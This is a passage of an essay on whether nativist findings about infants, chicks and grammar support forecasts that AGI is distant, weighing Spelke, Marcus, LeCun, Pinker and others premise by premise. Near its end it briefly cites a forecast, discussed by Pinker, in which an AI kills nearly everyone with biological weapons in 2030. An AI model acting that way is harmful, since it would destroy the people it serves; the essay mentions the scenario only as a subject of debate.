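# Why innate structure in the human mind need not mean that AGI is far off

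## What nativists claim, and what a forecast of AGI claims

Nativism is the view that minds use rich innate structure to acquire knowledge, and that much of this structure is specific to domains such as language, physical objects or number. Empiricism is the view that a few general learning mechanisms and experience are enough. The dispute goes back at least to Plato, who argued that an untaught slave boy already knew geometry. John Locke later took the empiricist side, likening the newborn mind to white paper. By the middle of the twentieth century most psychologists thought the empiricists had won. The linguist Noam Chomsky reopened the question in the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), and developmental psychologists have since studied it in experiments on infants and newborn animals.

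Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree widely about when anyone will build one, and some sceptics cite nativism as a reason to expect a long wait. They argue that evolution took a very long time to give human minds their starting equipment, that today's AI systems lack this equipment, and that AGI must therefore be distant. This argument bases a forecast about machines on a claim about how children come to know things. Both need to be defined before anyone can judge whether the claim supports the forecast.

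### How much is innate, and how specialised it is

Innate structure means algorithms, representational formats or knowledge that a system has before it learns. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review that found over two dozen uses of the word "innate", and settles on "acquired independently of learning". Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, prefers a definition that an experimenter can apply. Her *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) counts a cognitive system as innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with. This definition allows experience to change the system afterwards.

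Hardly anyone in the modern debate thinks the mind starts with nothing. As the philosophers Margolis and Laurence point out in *In Defense of Nativism*, something has to explain why children learn about their surroundings and rocks do not, and both camps usually take that something to be innate. In their account, the camps disagree about the number and kind of systems by which people acquire everything else. Empiricists posit few such systems and expect the same ones to work everywhere, so that a child learns grammar and learns that hidden objects persist by the same means. Nativists posit many, and hold that a good number are domain-specific and do not grow out of more general learning. Nativism in this sense is a theory of how learning works. It also comes in degrees, and a person can be a nativist about language and an empiricist about most other things.

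Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of deep learning, put the possibilities into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting connection weights after a reward, and leave the rest to *e*. Marcus attributes roughly this view to Locke. The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects that the formula makes a straw man of the empiricist. *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Buckner, 2023) argues that nearly all influential empiricists have granted the newborn mind some structure, and that even the behaviourists assumed a rich stock of biological needs, sensory mechanisms, attentional biases and reflexes.

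Buckner seems right about the history, but the formula still helps distinguish weak nativism from strong nativism. Weak nativism holds only that *a*, *r* and perhaps *k* exceed the bare minimum, which almost everyone accepts, including Buckner. Strong nativism holds that the three contain a great deal and that much of it is specific to particular domains. Domain-specificity matters as much as quantity because Marcus lets each variable be domain-general or domain-specific, and an empiricist could readily accept a mind with a very powerful general-purpose *a* and little else that is innate.

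Only strong nativism could support the argument that AGI is distant, because AI systems already have innate structure in the weak sense. Marcus himself notes that programmers make several choices before training a neural network, including the number of layers, what the inputs and outputs represent, the learning rule, and how fast the network learns.

For a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, Marcus listed ten candidates for what a strong nativist might put into *r* and *k*. Some are computational: structured representations like those of algebra, operations over variables, and a distinction between types and tokens (dogs in general and this particular dog). Others concern the physical world: representations of objects and what one can do with them; the ability to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and enduring individuals; an expectation that things are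 contiguous in space and time; a grasp of causality; and translational invariance, which means treating a pattern as the same when it shifts across the visual field. The last is a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun answered that none of the ten need be innate. Marcus later came to think the list was too short, because it left out time and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions.

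Part of that list came from Spelke, whose own proposal is better known among psychologists. She uses the term core knowledge for a small set of early-developing systems, each devoted to one kind of thing. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts at least six:

- places, with their distances and directions from one another
- objects, which are solid and move continuously
- agents, who cause things to happen and pursue goals efficiently
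- social beings, who engage with one another and share experiences
- number
- geometry, in the sense of the shapes by which people recognise kinds of things

On her account, these systems sit between perception and belief. They run automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but they represent abstract properties that we cannot see directly, such as the solidity of an object we have not touched. Researchers have found that the systems work in much the same way in the other animals they have studied.

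Core knowledge contains less than its name suggests. Spelke says that infants' representations of objects do not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. The nativists Margolis and Laurence would add a universal grammar and representations of possibility and of exact small numbers, among other things. Spelke has resisted a long list, partly because an infant with many specialised systems would need more information to work out which to use on a given occasion. "Rich innate structure" can therefore mean anything from half a dozen sparse systems to a large inventory, and a sceptic who appeals to it ought to state which.

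### The evidence from infants, chicks and grammar

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at different displays. An experimenter repeats one display until the infant loses interest and then shows two new ones. If infants reliably look longer at one of the two, the experimenter infers that it surprised them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known 1985 study in which five-month-olds watched a screen swing up from a table through 180 degrees and back again. Once they had tired of it, the experimenters put an object in the screen's path, where the rising screen hid it from view. In one version the screen came down as far as the object and swung back. In the other it continued to the table, apparently passing through the space where the object stood. The infants looked longer at the second version, which makes sense if they believed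 that the hidden object still existed and that two things cannot fill the same space. Jean Piaget, whose theory then dominated the field, had held that infants do not understand this until well past five months.

Five months is still a long time to look at the world, though, and work on younger infants at first seemed to favour learning. Philip Kellman and Spelke had shown four-month-olds a rod with a block hiding its middle. When the two visible ends moved back and forth together, the infants treated the rod as a single piece. Once the block was removed, two short rods with a gap between them surprised the infants more than one long rod did. *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (Spelke, 1998) reports that newborns showed the opposite pattern and two-month-olds had no preference. But two-month-olds succeeded when experimenters made the ends' shared motion easier to detect.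 Newborns have since succeeded too, with displays in rapid stroboscopic motion, so poor eyesight explains at least part of what had looked like missing knowledge.

Chicks allow a cleaner test, because they walk soon after hatching and experimenters can control everything they see. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with virtual-reality displays. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent their first four days with one moving virtual object and nothing that could hide it. Chicks become attached to such an object and try to stay near it. The experimenters then made the object disappear behind one of two screens. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen. Seven also succeeded in a harder version, in which a screen slid over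 the object and carried it off.

In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in an unnatural world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After seeing this thousands of times, a learner that simply tracked the statistics of its experience should have gone to the other screen. All four chicks instead went to the screen where the object had vanished, as did four chicks raised in a natural world.

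The samples are small, although each chick in the first experiment contributed more than 700 trials. Wood and colleagues also do not claim that experience plays no part. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity cross the developing retina. These waves are bounded and move along continuous paths, so a brain may get object-like training data before it has seen anything. And chicks raised with objects that *visibly* jump about do develop impaired object permanence. The findings may not carry over to children, but they show that evolution can build in an expectation that philosophers had supposed every creature must learn. How development builds it is a separate question, which Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) complain that core knowledge theory leaves unanswered.

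The best-known argument for nativism is the poverty of the stimulus argument, which concerns grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in roughly these steps.

1. A child learning a language has to find the correct generalisation among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is finite and noisy, and does not rule out most of the wrong ones.
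3. Children reliably arrive at the correct one anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a purely general-purpose learner could do that from the same input.
5. So children must bring biases specific to language.

*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, discusses the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" English forms many yes-or-no questions by moving a word such as "can" or "is" to the front, so "The man is here" becomes "Is the man here?" A child who hears only short sentences like that could settle on either of two rules: move the first such word in the sentence, or move the one that belongs to the main clause. In the statement "Eagles that can fly eat", "can" belongs with "fly". The first rule would turn this statement into "Can eagles that fly eat?", which would then mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?" But English speakers understand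 it only as asking whether eagles that fly are able to eat, as the second rule predicts.

Sentences that would show a child which rule is correct are rare. Yang and colleagues found that they made up 0.22% of the sentences that adults address to children, and cite an earlier count of below 0.1%. Yet children seem to follow the rule that depends on structure. Crain and Nakayama (1987) prompted thirty children aged three to five to ask yes-or-no questions and concluded that the results supported Chomsky.

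The crux is step 4. As Margolis and Laurence stress, the nativist has to show that general-purpose mechanisms could not have closed the gap between what children hear and what they know. Showing that the gap exists is not enough, because all induction goes beyond its evidence. People who have learned what a curry is, for example, can recognise one they have never tried, and nobody thinks this requires an innate faculty for curry. Yang and colleagues tested such mechanisms by training neural networks on text in quantities that a young child might hear. With as little as 10 million words, the networks did better than chance on a benchmark of four constructions that nativists have traditionally cited, including question formation. That weakens the "must" in step 5. However, the networks gained less from additional input than children appear to, though the tests for children and for networks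 differ too much for an exact comparison. None of three biases that the researchers built into the networks consistently removed this difference. Something about how efficiently children learn still needs explaining, and the explanation may or may not turn out to be innate grammar.

### Why every learner needs a bias, and why it need not be a human one

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. A child has one if she prefers the second rule to the first when everything she has heard so far fits both. Wood and colleagues recognise an inductive bias by two signs: it lets the learner draw conclusions that go beyond the training data, and it limits what the learner can pick up. Their chicks showed both, since they dealt with hidden objects without ever having seen an object being hidden, and they failed to learn the rule of the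 unnatural world.

The no-free-lunch theorem, a result in the theory of machine learning, makes some such bias compulsory. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no about each item in a collection, has seen the right answers for some of the items, and has three left. Eight patterns of answers for those three are consistent with everything it has seen. If all eight are equally likely, then whatever the learner guesses, it will get one and a half right on average, the same as if it had tossed a coin. With *n* items left there are 2ⁿ patterns, and the learner still gets half right on average. The theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this to show that no learning algorithm beats any other on cases it has not seen, when results are averaged over every possible way the world might be, with equal weight on each. A learner does better than chance only when the world has some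 regularity and the learner's bias suits it. Marcus concludes that *a* in his formula can never be zero, and cites a separate result by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the same conclusion about *r*.

The theorem proves only weak nativism, for machines as much as for people. Averaged over all possible worlds, even a child would do no better than a coin toss. To succeed, a learner needs a bias that fits the problems it actually faces, and more than one bias may fit. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos on how much the biases of standard methods differ. Neural networks assume continuity, graphical models assume that some variables are independent of one another given others, and instance-based methods assume that similar cases have similar answers. None of these assumptions is a theory of agents or of solid objects. Whether biases this general could be enough for AGI, given sufficient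 data, is an open empirical question that no theorem of this kind can settle.

### What a forecast of AGI claims

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI. On a demanding definition, a system is AGI only if it can do any intellectual job that people do, at least as well as a skilled professional, and can learn an unfamiliar job about as readily as a new employee would. A modest definition might require only that a single system pass a fixed set of varied tests at the level of an ordinary adult, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Marcus treats AGI as another name for "human-level" artificial intelligence, which could mean either. A system may meet the modest definition years before any system meets the demanding one, so a forecast has little content until the forecaster states which definition it uses.

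How AGI is defined also affects how relevant nativism is. Much of what nativists want to explain is how quickly children learn, and that speed is part of the demanding definition above but not the modest one.

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. One forecaster might give a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, with the remaining 20% on later dates or never. Her median is 2040. A second forecaster might have the same median but put 90% of his probability between 2036 and 2044. Quoting only their medians would hide their sharp disagreement about whether AGI could come within the next few years and whether it might fail to come this century. The claim that AGI is far off means that little of the probability falls on the near future. Anyone who offers evidence for that claim has to explain why the evidence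 should lower the probability of the early years in particular.

The nativist claim concerns how children come to know things, so findings about infants do not by themselves show that AGI is far off. If Spelke is right about all six systems, she would have been right about them in 1900, when nobody could build a computer, and she will still be right in whatever year somebody builds an AGI. The claim is not about engineers, what their machines already contain or how fast they find things out. Marcus wants AI researchers to take innateness far more seriously, but he offers no date for AGI in his paper, and he describes whether AGI requires machinery like ours as an open empirical question. To forecast when AGI will arrive, the sceptic needs further premises about machines and the people who build them.

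## The argument from innate structure to distant AGI, premise by premise

In its simplest form, the sceptic's argument runs as follows.

1. Human minds depend on rich innate structure, much of it specific to particular domains.
2. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that structure.
3. Therefore, AGI is far off.

The argument is invalid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose that Spelke is right about core knowledge and Chomsky is right about grammar. Suppose also that a company spends the next year training a system on so much text and video that it can do any intellectual job, even though it has nothing like the equipment that infants start with. Both premises are true in this story, yet AGI is only a year away. The story may be very unlikely, but a sceptic who thinks so should add the reason to the premises.

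Evolution's slowness does not show that AGI is far off. In an early-2023 conversation with Marcus, Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, said that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people, and he doubted that engineers could solve the remaining problems in a few decades. But the time evolution took is a guide to the time engineers will take only if they have to find the same thing by a similar kind of search. Number is one of Spelke's six systems, and evolution presumably spent a very long time on it, but the engineers who built pocket calculators did not have to reproduce it. They built something quite different that does arithmetic better. General intelligence may not be like arithmetic in this respect, but that would need a separate argument.

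### Six further premises

A sceptic can repair the argument by adding six premises about machines and the people who build them. One premise refers to scale, meaning the amount of data, parameters and computation developers use to train or run a model.

1. Human minds depend on rich innate structure, much of it specific to particular domains (nativism).
2. AGI needs the kind of structure that human minds have innately (the requirement premise).
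3. Present AI systems lack that structure (the absence premise).
4. Training at a feasible scale can neither produce that structure nor do its work (the no-substitute premise).
5. Therefore, developers will not reach AGI just by scaling up present methods.
6. Human researchers will need decades to find and build the missing structure (the slow-discovery premise).
7. AI systems will not shorten that search much (the no-machine-help premise).
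8. Once somebody finds the structure, turning it into AGI will take many more years (the slow-uptake premise).
9. Therefore, AGI is far off.

Without the requirement premise, the sceptic has a theory of how people come to think but no claim about what an AGI must contain. A machine can meet the requirement by learning the structure, so a system that picked up a concept of solid objects during training would qualify as well as one whose programmers had written the concept in. If the requirement premise alone is false, some design unlike the human mind could reach AGI. Such a design might also be hard to find, but the sceptic's estimate of how long it takes to find humanlike structure would not be an estimate of how long it takes to reach AGI.

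Even Marcus does not hold this premise in its strictest form. He told Booch that AGI was unlikely to be exactly humanlike and did not need to be a replica. He said that adaptivity mattered most and was "probably achievable by multiple means".

The sceptic needs the absence premise because a structure that machines already have cannot be what is delaying AGI. If only this premise is false, something else separates present systems from AGI, and the sceptic would have to identify it and start the argument again. The premise could also be true of every system on sale one year and false of one released the next, so evidence for it goes out of date, unlike evidence about infants.

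The no-substitute premise rules out two ways in which training might make up for a missing structure. Training might produce the structure itself. For example, a network might start without any representation of objects and end up with one. Or training might supply so much experience that the system can manage without the structure. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives a possible example of the second. Its writer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo has used this mileage to make up for whatever lets a teenager learn so quickly, but only partly, since its cars still make strange mistakes and cannot do anything except drive.

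If only the no-substitute premise is false, AGI needs something that present systems lack, but a large enough training run would provide it or an equivalent. The wait would depend on how fast companies could gather data and build data centres, and nobody would need to discover anything about the human mind. The no-substitute premise overlaps with the requirement premise, because if AGI strictly needs humanlike structure, nothing else can replace that structure. Someone who thinks, as Marcus does, that several designs could work has to show separately that training could not produce an equivalent.

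The last three premises concern time. Suppose that researchers working without help from AI would take 30 years to find the missing structure and another 10 to turn it into AGI, for a total wait of 40 years. If the slow-uptake premise alone is false and the second stage takes one year, the wait is still 31 years, so the sceptic could drop that premise and keep the conclusion. Slow uptake matters mainly if discovery comes early. If the slow-discovery premise alone is false and the search takes three years, slow uptake leaves a wait of 13 years, which many people in the field would still call long.

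The estimate of 30 years is based on researchers' unaided pace, so it is a good guide to when they will finish only if they stay unaided. This is why the argument needs the no-machine-help premise. If AI systems made the search four times as fast after five years, the remaining 25 years of work would take a little over six, and researchers would find the structure after about 11 years. The unaided estimate could be accurate and the forecast still wrong by nearly two decades. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sceptic has to defend a view about AI research as well as a view about the mind.

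### Doubting current methods and doubting that AGI is near

People often move from step 5 of the repaired argument, which is about methods, to step 9, which is about dates, without noticing the change. Even if no language model, however large, will ever be an AGI, a researcher could still publish the missing idea next spring, and somebody could build on it within a few years. The sceptic therefore needs the premises about time to conclude from step 5 that AGI is far off.

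A long wait for AGI also doesn't imply that current methods are inadequate. They might be sufficient in principle but need more electricity and chips than anyone can supply before 2060. AGI would then be far off even though researchers had no missing structure to find. A strict empiricist could hold this view.

The term "current methods" is ambiguous. According to *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), the software company Antithesis' summary of its founder's onstage interview with Marcus, he thinks that pure large language models will not reach AGI unless developers add symbolic techniques, meaning explicit procedures that operate on structured representations. He also thinks that the big AI companies have quietly begun to add them, and gives Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example. If he is right on both counts, we can infer little from the failure of pure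 language models about the systems that companies are building. Anyone who predicts that "current methods" will fail therefore needs to specify whether the prediction covers systems with symbolic techniques.

### What human learning implies about machines

The philosopher Robert Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) is the most direct treatment of how the old dispute carries over to AI. It classifies systems by their initial state, meaning what they contain before they learn. A nativist system starts with domain-specific features, while an empiricist system starts with only domain-general ones. For example, a network with a built-in module for tracking solid objects would be nativist, and one that started with only a rule for adjusting its connections in response to any kind of data would be empiricist.

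Long then distinguishes the claim that nativism is the *only possible* way to build human-level AI from the claim that it is the *most practical* way. He rejects both, for different reasons.

In *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, King (2024) argues against the claim that AI needs innate structure. He says its defenders rely on an analogy with the poverty of the stimulus, which fails because AI systems often have access to much more data than people do. He cites estimates of about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year for a child and about 300 billion for a language model, a number that keeps growing. On those estimates, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much as a model gets. Even if every child hears too little to learn without innate structure, a model could still get enough data, so a nativist conclusion about children would not carry over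 to AI.

This reply is weaker than the amount of data makes it seem, because more data helps only if it contains the right information. A billion sentences of the wrong kind could leave a learner as undecided between two rules as a thousand would. King also points out that people ground language in what they see and touch, whereas a language model learns from language alone. So a defender of the sceptic's argument could say that some of what infants know is rarely written down. But the defender would have to show this for each kind of knowledge, and knowledge missing from text might still be present in video.

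Long also finds evolution a compelling argument against the necessity of nativism. Natural selection began without any knowledge of objects, agents or grammar, and it produced creatures that have such knowledge. If a process that starts with no domain-specific structure can produce human-level intelligence, then building that structure in by hand cannot be the only way to do it. Booch used the same history to argue that AGI will take generations. The two arguments are compatible, since Long's is about what is possible rather than how long it takes. Someone can accept that a blind search would eventually work and still doubt that anyone has the resources to run one.

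On the practical claim, Long thinks that programmers who write knowledge into a system spare it the work of learning or evolving that knowledge, but lose the advantages of letting it do so. He thinks recent experience favours the empiricist. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this experience the "bitter lesson": researchers keep trying to encode the correct knowledge in AI systems, and more general methods that use large amounts of data and computation keep outperforming these attempts.

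Long's analysis removes the strongest reading of the requirement premise, on which no AGI is possible without humanlike structure at the start. But a sceptic can give up that reading and still forecast a long wait, provided the other routes will not reach AGI in the next few decades. That is a practical matter, and here Long relies on a track record. The record gives good reason to expect general methods to go on beating hand-coded knowledge, but they could do so and still take a long time to reach AGI. The record is weaker evidence that they will reach it at all, because every method so far, including the winners, has fallen short.

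King's main argument is that how language models learn bears on how people learn only if the two learn in the same way, and he thinks they plainly do not. If he is right, then by the same reasoning, how children learn is no guide to how machines will, unless someone can explain why machines *must* learn as children do. Developmental psychology does not supply that explanation, so a nativist who wants to forecast AGI needs to find it elsewhere.

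On the demanding definition, an AGI has to learn an unfamiliar job from little data, much as a child learns, so it will need strong inductive biases. But those biases need not be innate. A new employee brings decades of experience to the job, and a machine could likewise get its biases from earlier training on a lot of data. The demanding definition therefore makes it much more plausible that AGI needs *some* structure that makes learning fast, but it leaves open whether that structure has to resemble core knowledge and whether anyone has to build it in.

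King suggests another connection. He thinks it appropriate to model AGI on human cognition, following whatever capacities the best science finds, innate or not, because human cognition is the best example of general intelligence on the planet. This seems sensible as research advice, but it gives little support to the requirement premise, because we cannot tell from one working example which of its features are essential and which are accidents of its history.

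### How actual sceptics combine the premises

People who doubt that present methods will produce AGI disagree on other points. The table lists dated statements from Marcus, Booch, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Steven Pinker. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and his 2012 work on image recognition helped start the boom in deep learning. Transformer quotes him and LeCun, and the last statement comes from Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

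| Who and when | Statement | Premise it bears on | Wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, early 2023 | "if we need 7 discoveries, and find them once a decade, I still win" | Slow discovery, which he accepts only within limits | "quite possibly before the end of this century" |
| Booch, early 2023 | "more like a few generations" | Slow discovery | A few generations |
| LeCun, 2025 | "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" | No substitute | None given in the statement |
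| Sutskever, 2025 | "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" | No substitute | None given in the statement |
| Marcus, 2026, as Antithesis summarises him | The remaining challenges will take "at least a decade to solve" | Slow discovery | 2036 at the earliest |
| Pinker, September 2026 | "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous" | None of the six | None given in the statement |

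In 2023 Marcus and Booch agreed that language models were nowhere near AGI, and largely agreed about what was missing, including common sense, reasoning and an understanding of other minds. But their estimates of when AGI would arrive differed by generations. Marcus, who defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as that of people, saw no principled reason why it should take more than another 75 years. To test how pessimistic someone would have to be to push AGI past the end of the century, he supposed that it required seven discoveries at one per decade, which would take 70 years. He did not claim to know that seven was the right number.

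Marcus also gave a reason to doubt that uptake must be slow. Biology had stagnated, he said, because people wrongly thought that genes were proteins, and it moved very quickly once they dropped the idea. Oswald Avery worked out in 1944 that genes consist of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick had its structure by 1953, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had invented a way of copying it in the laboratory. Marcus thought AI might also speed up after researchers gave up their fixation on large language models. Computers would let them test new ideas quickly, and good ideas now spread through the field within months.

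Booch replied that even if researchers invent good components for reasoning, memory and planning, nobody knows how to assemble them into a mind. Scientists have mapped the whole nervous system of a common worm, but they still cannot build an artificial one. Marcus conceded much of this, calling the integration of the parts "a huge huge unsolved problem". Marcus's example of DNA does not resolve this objection either, because in that case one discovery led to the rest. If AGI needs several discoveries that are useless until they work together, progress after the first might be much slower.

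By 2026, Marcus's list of what was missing included better ways to build models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to extract structured representations from raw data. His "at least a decade" is only a lower bound, and it is a long wait only by the standards of people who expect AGI within a few years. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI might soon kill everyone. Marcus found parts of the warning plausible but disagreed with Coxon "around timing", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. So one of the best-known nativists in AI expects a slower path than the laboratories do, but he does not conclude that AGI is generations away.

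LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about language models but, as their 2017 debate showed, rejects his nativism. He thinks AI needs a better way to learn. His proposal, described in Transformer, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next word, and some video models predict individual pixels. JEPA instead compresses its input into a more abstract summary and makes its predictions there, which lets it discard irrelevant detail. LeCun wants to pair such a system with another that acts, observes what happens and applies the lesson elsewhere. A robot running one version has moved objects it had not encountered before. JEPA has innate structure in the weak sense, as every learner does, but LeCun expects it to learn about objects and causes from observation. If he is right, step 5 is true and the requirement premise is either false or easy to satisfy by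 training. Evidence about newborn chicks would then have almost no bearing on how long his programme will take.

According to Transformer, those who doubt that scaling is enough share a conviction that evolution gave human minds "some fundamental primitive of intelligence" that training on text cannot recreate. Whether this is nativism depends on what the primitive is. A single, very powerful rule for learning anything would be innate but domain-general, and an empiricist could welcome it. Such a rule is also compatible with Sutskever's statement that AI has returned to an "age of research". The kind of primitive also affects how long AGI might take. An inventory of specialised systems might require many separate discoveries, whereas a single rule might appear in one paper, or might go undiscovered for fifty years because no partial version of it works.

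François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test machine intelligence, is closer to Spelke. He designed the puzzles to draw on a few parts of core knowledge, such as objects, goals, number and simple geometry. Someone can therefore think that core knowledge belongs in an account of intelligence without thinking that AGI must be distant. If machines need only a few such things, it is less obvious that researchers will take decades to supply them.

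### Whether Pinker's doubts rest on nativism

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote *The Language Instinct*, one of the most widely read defences of nativism about language. But his exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives little evidence that nativism is behind his scepticism about AI.

Pinker and Alexander had argued about AI before. In 2022 they took part in an email discussion about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the dangers of AI. Pinker declined in his open letter six days later because he considered such debates a spectator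 sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead.

In one of his arguments, which Alexander quotes at length in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. A nativist who thinks of the mind as a set of specialised systems will naturally distrust talk of a single quantity, but the argument does not depend on nativism. A mind that had learned everything from experience would also be better at some problems than at others, and it would still need to run experiments.

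Alexander answers that abilities do tend to rise together, in people, in animals and in successive AI models. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, as he describes it, a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalls that in 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that later models would manage it, and GPT-4 did. He concludes from this that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below human level.

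The trophy example counts against defending the absence premise by collecting things that current models get wrong, since a model may fail at a task either because it lacks some structure or because it is too small. The single factor is weaker evidence. If developers make each new model larger and train it on more text, its scores on many tests will tend to rise together whatever is going on inside, and this pattern does not show how far they can rise. Pinker's point about mechanisms, meanwhile, does not rule out a machine that has a mechanism for every kind of problem that people can solve. Neither man's argument on this point gives a date for AGI.

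Pinker's other complaint is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He also admits, according to the same report, that he underestimated how capable language models would become. A nativist could strengthen the complaint by adding that natural selection gave people their appetite for power, and that a machine need not share it. That would be a reason to worry less about what an AGI would want, but it would apply equally to an AGI built next year, so it gives no reason to think AGI is far off.

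Much of the exchange is about extinction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one version of it, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker then turns to Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Someone could expect AGI in five years or in fifty whether or not they accept those figures, so Pinker's doubts about extinction should not be counted as a nativist's forecast of distant AGI.

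### The argument at its strongest

None of these people defends all six premises together, so we should build the best case for doing so. An obvious objection is that doubts about six premises add up. If a sceptic gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. But a thoughtful sceptic would deny that they are independent, because the facts that make one premise likely also make others likely.

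If Spelke is right, the core systems run unconsciously, so people cannot describe them by looking inward. Decades of experiments on infants have produced a short list of these systems, with much left to explain. This supports the premise that discovery will be slow, since engineers cannot copy structure that nobody can describe. The no-substitute premise also gains support, because people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted from infancy, and text may therefore contain little trace of it for a model to learn from. This would also help explain why present systems lack the structure.

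Suppose also that the systems work only in combination, so that a representation of objects is of little use without representations of places and agents. Researchers who found one part would see hardly any improvement, and might abandon a correct idea because it did not seem to help. Finding all the parts would then take longer, and so would making them work together, which was Booch's worry about architecture. Evolution could have assembled such a system gradually because each stage only had to help some animal survive, whereas an AI company needs each stage to compete with a language model.

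On Marcus's account, funding makes this worse. He complained in 2023 that most of the money was going to language models and that the fixation on big data had deprived other approaches of support. If so, the success of scaling delays the search for whatever scaling cannot provide. And if finding new structure takes the flexible understanding that present systems lack, those systems would be least useful for the most important part of the research, so the absence premise also supports the no-machine-help premise.

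On this view, someone who accepts the requirement premise should be fairly confident of the rest. If she gives it an 80% chance, and gives each further premise a 95% chance on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, the probability of all six comes to about 62%. (This is not her probability that AGI is far off, which could be higher, because AGI might be late for reasons that have nothing to do with innate structure.)

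Some of the premises are weaker than others. A system can speed up research without having the insights itself, by writing code or running thousands of experiments, and Marcus himself counted fast testing by computer as a reason for optimism. The case for the no-substitute premise relies on text, so it is less persuasive for systems that also learn from video or by controlling robots. Language models may also lose funding if they stop improving. Marcus guessed in 2023 that within five years a substantial part of the field would be looking at other approaches.

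Because the premises are linked, a single finding can also weaken several of them. Suppose an ordinary network trained on video acquires a robust understanding of hidden objects and uses it in situations quite unlike its training. The absence premise and the no-substitute premise would then both fail for that piece of core knowledge. Slow discovery would matter less too, since nobody would have to work out the structure before a machine could have it. A sceptic whose premises tend to be true or false together can be more confident in the whole argument, but she should be prepared to lower that confidence sharply after a single experiment.

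## Whether AGI needs innate structure or can use more data and computing power instead

King objected to applying the poverty of the stimulus argument to machines because they get far more language than children do, and newer figures show an even wider gap than his. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, puts a child's exposure at under 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same earlier study and gets between 100 million and a billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). Tokens are not quite words, but by this rough comparison the models got tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much language as a teenager has heard.

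Children are therefore much more sample-efficient than language models, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of performance. Part of this efficiency seems to develop after birth, although a nativist will credit innate structure. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) pictures each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and she starts to say the word once the bucket is full. If the drops stayed the same size, doubling her age would double the odds that she says a given word. Frank fitted this model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. On his estimates, the drops grow so fast that doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex"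 a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and found that the drops did not grow for these models.

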